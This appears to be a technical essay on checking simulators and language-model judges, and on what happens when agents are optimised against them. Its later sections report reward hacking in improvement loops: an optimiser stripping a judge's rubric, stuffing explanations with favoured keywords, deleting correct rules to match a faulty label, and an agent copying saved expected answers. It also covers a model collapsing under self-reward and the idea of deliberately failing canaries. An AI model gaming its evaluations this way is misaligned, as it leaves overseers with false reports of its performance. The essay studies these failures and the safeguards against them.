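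An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent on all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If the operators of a self-improvement loop made that switch halfway through, they could record a gain of about nine percentage points without any change to the agent.

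A single simulated customer also hides differences between people. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The simulated results were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A loop that relies on such a simulator could widen the gap between these groups without anyone noticing.

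### Checking a simulator and spending real trials

People use simulators because they can't test every candidate in the real world. The procedure below starts with checks that need no new trials, and runs new trials only for cases that could change a decision.

1. **Replay old records.** Feed real actions from past sessions into the simulator and compare its results with what happened. Compare the stored data separately from the reply, and report cases where several things change on their own. A high overall score can come mostly from actions that change nothing.

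2. **Run a few varied candidates in both places.** Around ten candidates of different quality and style are more informative than one candidate tested ten times as much, because the loop depends on the ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing a smaller set of tasks for people that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases. Repeating some real trials with different people shows how much of the disagreement is ordinary noise.

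3. **Test the winners of a long search.** Suppose ordinary candidates average 70% in the simulator and 65% in reality, while the winners get 90% and 66%. The search has gained 20 simulated points and one real point, so nearly all of its progress comes from exploiting the simulator. The first two checks would have missed this.

4. **Look where the winners go.** Spend the next trials on situations that the winning candidates reach often and the real records rarely contain. Cases where two differently built simulators disagree are also good choices. Keep some trials for randomly chosen cases, because two simulators can share the same fault.

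5. **Repair the simulator, then check it on fresh cases.** The trials that exposed a fault can guide the repair, but confirming it takes a held-out set of real cases. Then run the search again, since it may find a different fault.

The number of real trials needed depends heavily on the size of the error they must detect. If the simulated success rate is 78% and the real one is 64%, about 75 real trials have an 80% chance of revealing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 70% and 65%, the same chance requires nearly 700. Both calculations require enough simulated runs to know the simulated rate almost exactly. A small team can therefore detect a badly misleading simulator quite easily, but would struggle to confirm that a gain of two or three percentage points is real.

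Simulated and real trials can also be combined in one estimate. Suppose an agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 of those tasks, chosen at random and repeated with real people, it succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 66% in reality. Subtracting this 14-point gap from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 64% for the full set. If tasks usually have the same outcome in simulation and in reality, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 100 real trials alone. However, the correction applies only to that agent. The next agent selected may exploit the simulator more, so it needs its own real trials.

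## Setting up a language-model judge and measuring its agreement with people

Builders usually use a language-model judge to assess qualities that tests and simulators can't, such as whether a letter is clear or a web page looks good. The builder's choices of what the judge is shown and what kind of verdict it returns can change its agreement with people by more than ten percentage points.

### One output or a pair

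A judge can score each output separately (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). Pointwise scores are convenient for an improvement loop because each candidate needs only one call, and the loop can compare its score with a fixed passing mark or with earlier scores. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates would take 4,950 calls, but a loop can avoid most of them by comparing each candidate only with the current version.

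Pointwise scores are often too coarse to pick a winner. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores, and when it scored four responses, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time. In a test on matched pairs, having the judge compare the responses directly instead of scoring them separately cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. With ties broken at random, the judge picked the better response 80.6% of the time, up from 60.5%, compared with 50% by chance.

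*WebDevJudge* (2025), a test of judges on web development, also found pairwise judging consistently better. The advantage was large in *CriterAlign* (2026), which tried to predict people's preferences between pieces of code. Scoring each response separately on a list of criteria and comparing the totals predicted the person's choice just under half the time. A method that asked which response was better on each criterion predicted it 61.8% of the time.

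However, a pairwise judge will pick a winner even when both letters are bad, so a loop that should accept only usable candidates still needs an absolute check. The order of the two outputs can also affect the verdict.

### With or without a reference answer

If builders have a reference answer, they can put it in the judge's prompt so that the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Many of the judges that Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested went wrong when they tried to solve the problem. But a judge with a reference answer may reject a valid solution that looks different, and it will repeat any mistake in the reference.

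In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured both effects with a judge that checked the quality of coding tasks. When the judge decided whether a task's tests matched its instructions, seeing the accepted repair raised its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 78.7 to 81.2. The percentages fit a set of 47 tasks with the relevant label, which would mean that the judge found four more of these but mislabelled three others. The repair therefore changed which mistakes the judge made more than how many. When the judge decided whether the instructions were clear, seeing the repair lowered its F1 score from 92.3 to 90.8.

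### One overall score or a rubric

A holistic judge gives one overall verdict. It can consider qualities that nobody thought to list, but the builders can't easily see what drove the score, and the judge can miss a serious fault in an output that looks good on the surface. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge scores one by one.

To judge web pages, the Qwen Team used checklists averaging 25.9 items. About 38% of the items covered whether the page worked, 19% its content and 13% its visual quality, with the rest on layout, ease of use and technical matters. The judge scored each item from 0 to 10 and was told to give a partly implemented feature between 4 and 7. The team reports that good rubrics also made human reviewers agree more often, partly because people otherwise tended to favour impressive pages that did not work.

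A rubric can leave out something important or give it the wrong weight. If all the items in the Qwen Team's checklists count equally, function has nearly three times as much influence as appearance, which may be wrong for an art gallery's website. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead generates criteria, adds existing metrics, and sets their weights by regression on fewer than 100 human ratings. With one model as the judge, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's verdicts on product descriptions, compared with 0.27 for a judge that used the original instructions for human raters. The method is less dependable on very small datasets. On 72 travel plans, with a different judge model, the correlation was slightly negative.

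Who writes the rubric also matters. Chandwani and Gupta (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more when experts wrote the rubrics than when language models did. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 with the experts' rubrics and 0.46 with the language models'. This shows that the experts' rubrics were easier to apply consistently, though the judges could still have been consistently wrong.

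Rubrics seem to matter less when the judge compares outputs directly. In *WebDevJudge*, a rubric clearly beat a simple rating scale for scoring single outputs, but the two did about equally well for comparing pairs. *CriterAlign* did improve pairwise judging with criteria, by discarding those whose verdict depended on the order of the responses and adding guidance based on human preferences. It reached 66.3% accuracy, while a single overall comparison reached about 60%.

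### Reading the work or using it

A judge that only reads code and looks at screenshots can miss a menu that never opens or a form that accepts an impossible date. Builders can give the judge tools to run the program, search its files or operate the page, so that it can check behaviour directly.

Giving a judge tools takes more computing and adds ways to fail. The Qwen Team's task-quality judge could explore a project and run commands, and the version that also saw the accepted repair took 27 turns on average. A judge with tools can run the wrong test or fail to operate a feature that works. Candidate code needs a sealed environment so that it can't alter the files or instructions the judge reads.

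### Four biases and their tests

A bias is an error that favours a particular kind of output, so scoring more cases does not remove it. Builders can test for the best-known biases before using the judge in a self-improvement loop.

| Bias | The error | Standard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | The verdict depends on which output comes first | Swap the order and count the verdicts that change |
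| Length | A longer output scores higher without being better | Pad an output with repetition or unused code and score it again |
| Leniency | The judge passes work that people would reject | Submit outputs with known faults and count how many pass |
| Self-preference | The judge favours its own model's outputs more than people do | Have people and the judge compare the same pairs, then compare how often each chooses that model |

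Position bias can still be large in recent models. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two research proposals experts would prefer. Swapping the order of the proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger swings tended to be less accurate, even though the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, consistent accuracy, to account for order effects. A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right output in both orders. A judge that always picks the first output has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of zero. A judge that picks at random each time has a consistent accuracy of 25%, so the chance level is 25% rather than the usual 50%.

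A loop can also discard unstable verdicts. In *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), three models from different families compared pairs of products for shoppers' searches, seeing each pair in both orders. A model that picked different products in the two orders counted as abstaining on that pair. Of 23,000 pairs, 12,350 got no verdict from any model, and the remaining verdicts conflicted on only 139. The labels on the other 10,511 pairs are more trustworthy, but those pairs are probably easier to judge.

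**Length.** The padding has to leave quality unchanged, because a longer answer may really be more complete. Ryan and colleagues use a more general version of this test with two measures:

sensitivity = share of outputs whose score falls after someone deliberately makes them worse

stability = 1 − average of |original score − score after a harmless rewrite|

Scores here run from 0 to 1. A judge needs both stability and sensitivity, since one that gives every output the same score is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity. Keeping the sign of each score change makes length bias easier to detect. If padding raises nearly every score by 0.05, stability is still 0.95, but a search could exploit that increase repeatedly.

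**Leniency.** In Iyengar's tests, described earlier, judges accepted about half of the wrong answers to competition mathematics problems. Stricter instructions can lower scores but may not improve the ranking. When the Qwen Team gave its web-page judges a stricter prompt, scores fell and spread out, but the models stayed in the same order. Leniency therefore matters most when a loop uses a fixed passing mark.

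**Self-preference.** A judge may pick its own model's output often because that output is better, so its choices need to be compared with people's. If the judge picks that model in 70% of pairs and people pick it in 55% of the same pairs, the 15-point gap suggests bias. This bias is most dangerous when candidates come from several models. In one Qwen Team experiment, a single model both wrote software projects and scored them, so a general bias toward its own style would have raised all the scores together. Training a smaller model on the projects that scored at least 8 out of 10 gave a final benchmark score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for training on a random sample of the same size.

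### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases where the judge and a person give the same verdict. This can look high when nearly everything passes. Suppose both check 100 letters to customers:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

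They agree on 90 letters. But a judge that accepted everything would also agree on 90. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the two gave their verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. In the example, e = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868, so κ = (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868) = 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

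Kappa indicates a problem here but not which kind of error the judge is making. The table shows that the judge accepted eight of the ten letters that the person rejected, a false acceptance rate of 80%. If half of the letters had been bad and the judge had kept the same error rates, raw agreement would have been only about 59%. Kappa also changes with the mix of good and bad cases, so anyone choosing a judge for an acceptance gate should ask for the whole table.

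### What happens to ties

Agreement figures for pairwise comparisons depend heavily on whether ties are counted. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study of language-model judges by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced a set of chat questions called MT-Bench. GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of comparisons where both had a clear preference, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. With ties included, its agreement was 66%. The higher figure describes an old model, short chat answers and comparisons without ties, though people have since cited "over 80% agreement" as if it applied to judges in general.

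*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, found the same drop when comparing a judge with human annotators. The judge agreed with the human on 72.4% of the pairs where the human had a preference. With ties as a third verdict, agreement fell to 51–53%, depending on how small a difference in scores counted as a tie, and kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28. Human annotators often declared ties, whereas the judge's scores were rarely exactly equal.

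Ties are also more common where judging is harder. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Leaving ties out therefore gives a best-case estimate of a judge's agreement with people. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides 6,858 human comparisons of websites, with every tie removed, so a judge's accuracy on them will probably overstate how well it handles two nearly identical versions of a page.

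A tie can mean that two outputs are equally good or that the reviewer could not tell which was better. *FigmaEval* (2026), a benchmark for interface design, records the second case separately. This is worth copying because a self-improvement loop can ignore a true tie but may need a better reviewer when the current one cannot judge.

### Ranking systems and judging single outputs

A judge can rank systems well even if it is often wrong about single outputs, because many of its errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer system A's output to system B's on 60% of tasks, and the judge identifies the preferred output 65% of the time, making its mistakes at random. It then picks A on 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of tasks. Over 671 tasks, it has about a 94% chance of ranking A first.

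That success depends on the gap between the systems. If people prefer A on only 51% of tasks, the same judge has about a 56% chance of ranking A first. Two versions of an agent that differ by one edit may be this close, so a good ranking of very different models is weak evidence that a judge can guide a self-improvement loop. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that consistently favours one system, such as a preference for long answers.

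Studies of judges usually measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of systems and counts C, the pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order, and D, the pairs they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

*FigmaEval* uses a version that allows for ties, with T_h pairs tied only in the human ranking and T_q tied only in the judge's:

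τ_b = (C − D) / √[ (C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_q) ]

Another common statistic, Spearman's correlation, gives more weight to systems that the two rankings place further apart. Both statistics run from −1, for opposite rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

The size of a score difference can show which verdicts to trust. In *ReFigBench*, the judge's agreement with people was close to chance when scores differed by less than two points, and 87% when they differed by more than ten. *WebCraftBench* (2026), which tests generated web applications, matched human votes on 168 of 197 pairs (85.3%) and, after excluding the pairs with the smallest score differences, on more than 90% of the rest. Reviewers had checked and corrected those votes, which may have made them easier to match than raw ones. When the judge's margin is small, a loop could keep the current version or send the pair to a person.

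A judge that is better at picking the best output is also not necessarily better at filtering out bad ones. The Qwen Team tested judges on whole software projects, using unit test results as the ground truth. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 67.3% at picking the best candidate, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 54.5%. But among the projects that each judge scored at least 8 out of 10, the average test score was 0.595 for Qwen and 0.611 for DeepSeek. That difference is too small to show that DeepSeek filters better, but Qwen had no visible advantage at filtering despite its clear lead at picking the best candidate.

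### The Qwen Team's web-page judge

The Qwen Team's study of web pages shows that a judge can rank models well but do much worse on single comparisons. It covered 671 web-development tasks and eight models. Two judge models, each with a default and a strict prompt, scored the pages from screenshots and source code using the checklists described above.

| Judge | Spearman correlation with people | Kendall's tau | Agreement on single comparisons |
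| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% default, 41.4% strict |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% default, 36.1% strict |

Eight models form 28 pairs, so these values of Kendall's tau mean that Qwen3.7-Plus put four pairs in the wrong order and Qwen3.6-Max put three. Someone choosing a judge by rank correlation would therefore pick Qwen3.6-Max, even though it agreed with people on about 970 fewer of the 15,698 individual comparisons under the default prompt.

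The team calls the measure in the last column "battle agreement" and gives counts, but no formula or rule for ties, so its meaning has to be inferred. The 15,698 comparisons are probably between pairs of pages for the same task, with some missing, since comparing all eight models on every task would give 671 × 28 = 18,788. Ties almost certainly count as a separate verdict. If every comparison had a winner, 34% agreement would mean the judge usually preferred the worse page, and it could hardly have ranked the models so well.

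Suppose people called half of the comparisons ties, the judge almost never did, and it picked the same winner as people in 80% of the rest. Agreement would then be 40%. Many ties in the judge's own scores would also lower agreement, which might be why it rose a little with the strict prompt, which spread the scores out. The closest comparison for the 34% to 41% is therefore the 51% to 53% in *ReFigBench*, which also includes ties. The 85.3% in *WebCraftBench* is not comparable.

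Under either reading, the judge poorly predicted what people would say about two particular pages. Yet changing the prompt or the amount of reasoning did not change how it ranked the models, and the two judge models gave almost the same ranking. Checking that a judge gives the same verdict under different settings therefore can't replace comparing its verdicts with people's.

### A judge that operates the page

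The team then built an interactive judge, which works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task, the checklist and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser, recording the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

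Writing all the actions in advance takes less computing than choosing each one after seeing the last result, and the team also hoped it would keep one mistake from leading to others. But an unexpected pop-up could spoil the rest of the test.

The team trained models by reinforcement learning against this interactive judge and two static ones. Models trained against the static judges wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

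This is probably because a static judge has to infer behaviour from code. Fifty extra lines for an animated menu make a page look more complete even if the menu never opens. In the interactive test, the program clicks the menu and the judge sees what happens, so the extra lines add little to the score unless they work. The protection is only partial, because the interactive judge still sees the source code and can't see the effect of any action missing from the list.

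The interactive judge also helped in a simpler kind of training. The team had a model write four pages for each task, used the judge to decide which to keep, and trained the model on those. The model's score in the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, rose from 1,509 to 1,545, but the interactive judge also scores that benchmark, so the human evaluation is better evidence. Neither result shows how much a static judge would have helped.

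Scoring the same recordings repeatedly typically changed a model's QwenWebBench rating by 8 to 11 points. If two versions of a model are each scored once with a typical error of 11 points, the difference between their ratings has a typical error of about 16. A 36-point gain is probably real, but an apparent 10-point gain in a self-improvement loop could easily be noise.

### Judging research proposals

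A judge can check how a web page behaves, but it has to assess a research proposal before anyone has run the experiments. TASTE tests whether models can predict experienced researchers' preferences among AI safety research proposals.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals to answer research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each question's proposals. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

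The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. To get the human figure, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not discussed it with the person who provided the label, then checked whether the proposal preferred in the label also had the higher score. This estimate covers 85 pairs, excluding ties. They also report a more direct comparison, using only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, which gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs. With chance agreement at 50%, accuracies of 60% and 77% correspond to kappas of about 0.20 and 0.54.

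The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion and filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. A judge choosing between ordinary proposals would therefore have no reliable human verdict to imitate, so even a perfect score on TASTE would not show that it could guide a self-improvement loop.

The models erred partly because they paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, even though the researchers' rubric, which the models also saw, said not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. By subtraction, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

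More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but did not consistently help the other models. Pairwise judging had little advantage here, since Fable 5 was 58% accurate when it scored each proposal separately, to two decimal places.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and models in *TASTE* both had too little to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. This is a fair reason not to treat 60% as the limit of what models can do. The objection also applies to the labels, since a researcher with a day to read the related work might prefer a different proposal.

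Because there are so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Nearly all the models scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set for a related skill, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores.

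## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge

Most tests of how well a judge agrees with people use outputs that were not optimised against that judge. An improvement loop builds each new candidate from earlier ones that the judge scored highly, and this changes which of the judge's errors do the most harm.

Suppose a judge scores letters to customers from 0 to 10. Its score for the same letter varies by about half a point between readings. It also adds 0.2 points for every apology, whether or not the letter needs one. For ordinary letters, which contain one or two apologies, the random variation is the bigger problem.

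Over many rounds of optimisation, a small consistent bias in a judge can outweigh its larger random errors. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to a letter's score for each apology, even if the apology doesn't improve the letter. If each round compares ten equally good variants, luck raises the winner's score by about 0.8 points, but that gain disappears when the judge scores the letter again. The 0.2 points for an apology recur at every reading, and the next round's variants inherit the apology. After twenty rounds that each add an apology, the letter scores 4 points too high. Averaging several readings would reduce the random error but not the reward for apologies, so the search would find that reward more easily.

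### Four failures in working loops

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running improvement loops on commercial work. Most of the loops rewrote the prompt of an agent that reviewed contracts or checked them against company policy. Another rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5, to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. In both kinds of loop, a language model called the optimiser proposed the new wording.

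In the repository loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. Without any criteria, the judge answered in free prose and left out the rating fields that the scoring software expected. The software silently recorded a 3 for every missing rating. These constant 3s differed from the reference scores by 0.92 points on average, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt. A person discovered this during an audit.

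Treating an unreadable reply as a failure would have prevented it. Adding a second measure, such as the correlation between the two sets of ratings, would also have prevented it, because a judge that rates every repository 3 does not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

In a loop for checking company policy, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each fault with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. According to Wahi, the agent's precision at finding faults did not change. These loops scored reasoning separately from the agent's other results, so a reader could notice that only the reasoning score had jumped.

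The size of that jump is uncertain. None of Wahi's policy test suites has more than 19 cases, so 23.1% is probably 3 out of 13. But 80.0% isn't possible with 13 cases, so the two figures probably come from different numbers of cases.

Another loop damaged an agent because of a wrong label. A program labelled clauses by searching reviewers' feedback for a particular piece of text, and marked a clause as acceptable whenever that text was missing, so an agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses counted as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and marked this as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

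The simplest exploit was copying. In early runs, the agents could read files, and their folders contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. On a set of 47 contract cases, an agent copied these answers and scored 47 out of 47. With no file tools and no saved results, the same agent scored 32 (68.1%). Wahi reports both conditions for six test suites. Runs that used saved answers scored 100% on every suite, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

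Wahi concludes that a language-model judge should advise the loop but not have the final say. However, only the keyword stuffing exploited a judge's preferences. The faulty label and the saved answers would have corrupted the scores from an ordinary script just as badly. In the case of the gutted prompt, the judge was the candidate, and a script scored it by measuring the distance between two sets of numbers. The four cases are better evidence that a search can exploit any step between a candidate and its score, including steps that nobody thinks of as part of the verifier.

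### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Wahi's repository judge did have its own consistent error, leniency. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, which crashes the program under sustained load. A human expert gave that service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a package that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the package's error handling as defensive. It had found the relevant code but mistaken a fault for a strength, so telling it to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

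Wahi tried to correct the judge in six rounds, each tested on 54 repositories. The table shows the number of repositories where the judge's score exactly matched the reference, calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
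| 3 | A maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for interfaces that never close their subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions did not help. The last round kept the rubric and only required the judge to write its reasons before its score. A language model writes its reply in order, so a score written first cannot depend on the reasons that follow it. Wahi infers that restricting what a judge can do is more effective than instructing it to use different criteria.

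That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Wahi presents the gain as a rise from 42.6% to 51.9%, which compares the last round with the worst one. In the last round, the judge matched only three more repositories than it had with the original prompt. Repeating an unchanged test usually changed a result by at most one case, so the gain of three is probably more than random variation between runs. But a different sample of 54 repositories could easily show no gain. The drop in average error is somewhat stronger evidence because that measure also counts near misses. Wahi doesn't report a test of the new order with the original rubric.

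The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. A language model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, scored the other 39. For most repositories, an exact match therefore means that two models agreed. Wahi discloses this and notes that it gives a language model the kind of authority the report argues against.

Tuning a judge on a few cases can also make it look better than it is. The judge matched 80% of the human scores on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15 and the judge still matched 12 of them, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting or errors in the scores that the other model supplied could explain the gap.

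### Letting mechanical checks overrule the judge

PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response, divides the work among four language-model agents. The Critic diagnoses why cases failed, the Optimizer drafts a change to the prompt, and the Teacher grades the draft against a rubric. These three have no access to tools or the held-out cases. The Orchestrator runs the tests and applies changes, but only after a draft has passed the required checks.

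For a current prompt S and a proposed change p, the acceptance rule has two steps:

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks run first, and the Teacher cannot overrule them. They reject a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions (five for a major restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.

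Starting with the checks that need the least computing also reduces the total used. In one run with 100 cases, the three advisory agents used about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while evaluating the cases used about 45 million.

Over roughly 50 rounds of changes, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals and describes each as a harmful change that the system stopped. This overstates how many harmful changes the system stopped. Two of the rejected changes exceeded the limit of one example, but the Optimizer's instructions allowed three, so the two sets of rules conflicted. Another was the gutted prompt, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. Three changes told the agent to use tools, and one entry records the run that copied saved answers.

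In each of the remaining six, the Teacher approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher can read a proposed instruction but can't observe its effects, so the loop could reject these changes only after applying them and measuring the results.

That measurement, R, depends partly on language-model judges. One decides which cases pass in the contract suites and another scores the reasoning in the policy suites, so R includes their errors. A change that fills every explanation with terms that a judge scores highly could pass all the mechanical checks and raise R. Only the Teacher, also a language-model judge, could then stop it. When the Teacher rejects a draft, the Optimizer gets up to three attempts and retains the earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft accepted on the third attempt may have improved or may only suit the Teacher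 better.

Wahi's most original remedy is to plant impossible cases, called canaries, among the test cases. The idea came from a mistake in the set of 47 contract cases, where one expected answer treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No honest review would reach that answer, so an agent that passed the case had almost certainly seen it. If an agent passes a canary, the operators look for a leak before trusting any of its results.

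A canary takes up one case per suite and can reveal a leak that nobody anticipated. It does not reveal keyword stuffing, which needs no access to the answers. An agent could also recognise the canary and fail it deliberately, although Wahi has not seen this happen. The optimiser should never see the canary among the failed cases, because it might add a rule about full stops to pass it. In PROCTOR, that would mean putting the canary among the held-out cases, but suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out cases.

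Wahi's best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases comes from the 100-case suite. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases. It also rose by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which is encouraging but amounts to only two cases.

Wahi wrote the report alone, used a single family of models and could not release the systems. The report also doesn't compare the loops with the same loops running without the safeguards. It shows convincingly that these failures happen in real work, but it can't show how common they are or how many of them PROCTOR prevents.

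### Judges that share the model's weights

Wahi's judges and agents came from the same model family. Self-rewarding training goes further by using one model for both jobs. The model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on the resulting preferences. Chen and colleagues trace the approach to *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, where each round's updated model also became the next round's judge. This could help because a better model might also judge better, but a model that misclassifies a false step as valid could both write that step and approve it.

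Majority voting is a simpler way for a model to reward itself. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters write 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it:

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

This can work because a model's correct solutions all end in the same answer, while its wrong answers often differ from one another. The most common answer is therefore right more often than the answer from a single attempt.

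Training on majority votes has both a benefit and a danger. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. Training on majority votes makes the most common answer to each problem even more common. If this continues until the model always gives the same answer to each problem, and nothing else changes, it will get the first 60 problems right every time and the other 40 wrong every time.

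Average accuracy has risen from 48% to 60%, but the model no longer produces the right answer to any of the 40 harder problems. Further training on those problems can't bring the right answers back. All 32 solutions to each problem now agree and earn the same reward, so the reward no longer favours any of them. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness will also trust these wrong answers.

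Other rewards based on a model's confidence have the same weakness, because they make its preferred answer more likely whether or not it is right. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which rewarding agreement made models more consistent when answering questions about images. However, the models could rely on what usually goes with the words in the question and use the image too little.

### Early gains and later collapse

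Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on three other sets from competitions. With each training set, majority voting raised accuracy to a peak of roughly double the original model's. With two of the sets, MATH and past problems from the American competition AIME, it worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The peak was about 75% of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO, and the smaller model collapsed on MATH when trained for more than two passes through the data.

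Accuracy can collapse even when every reward is correct, so a collapse alone does not prove that a model is exploiting its reward. Here, however, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped just as its accuracy fell. A model that answers 1 to every problem always agrees with itself and earns the highest possible reward. On hard problems, this trick may be easier to learn than the mathematics.

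Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same time on all the test sets. Correct answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 170, were enough to choose a good stopping point.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every problem, and the training used those answers throughout. This was much more stable and gave about the same accuracy, because the model could no longer change the labels by changing its own votes.
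- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of DAPO caused no collapse in three passes through the data. Agreement among the model's own answers was good enough for choosing the easy problems, so this needed no correct answers.

The third remedy may only delay the collapse. On the easy problems, the average reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, so the model had little to gain from either better mathematics or the trick. Keeping the labels fixed is a more direct solution, but it preserves every mistake in the original votes.

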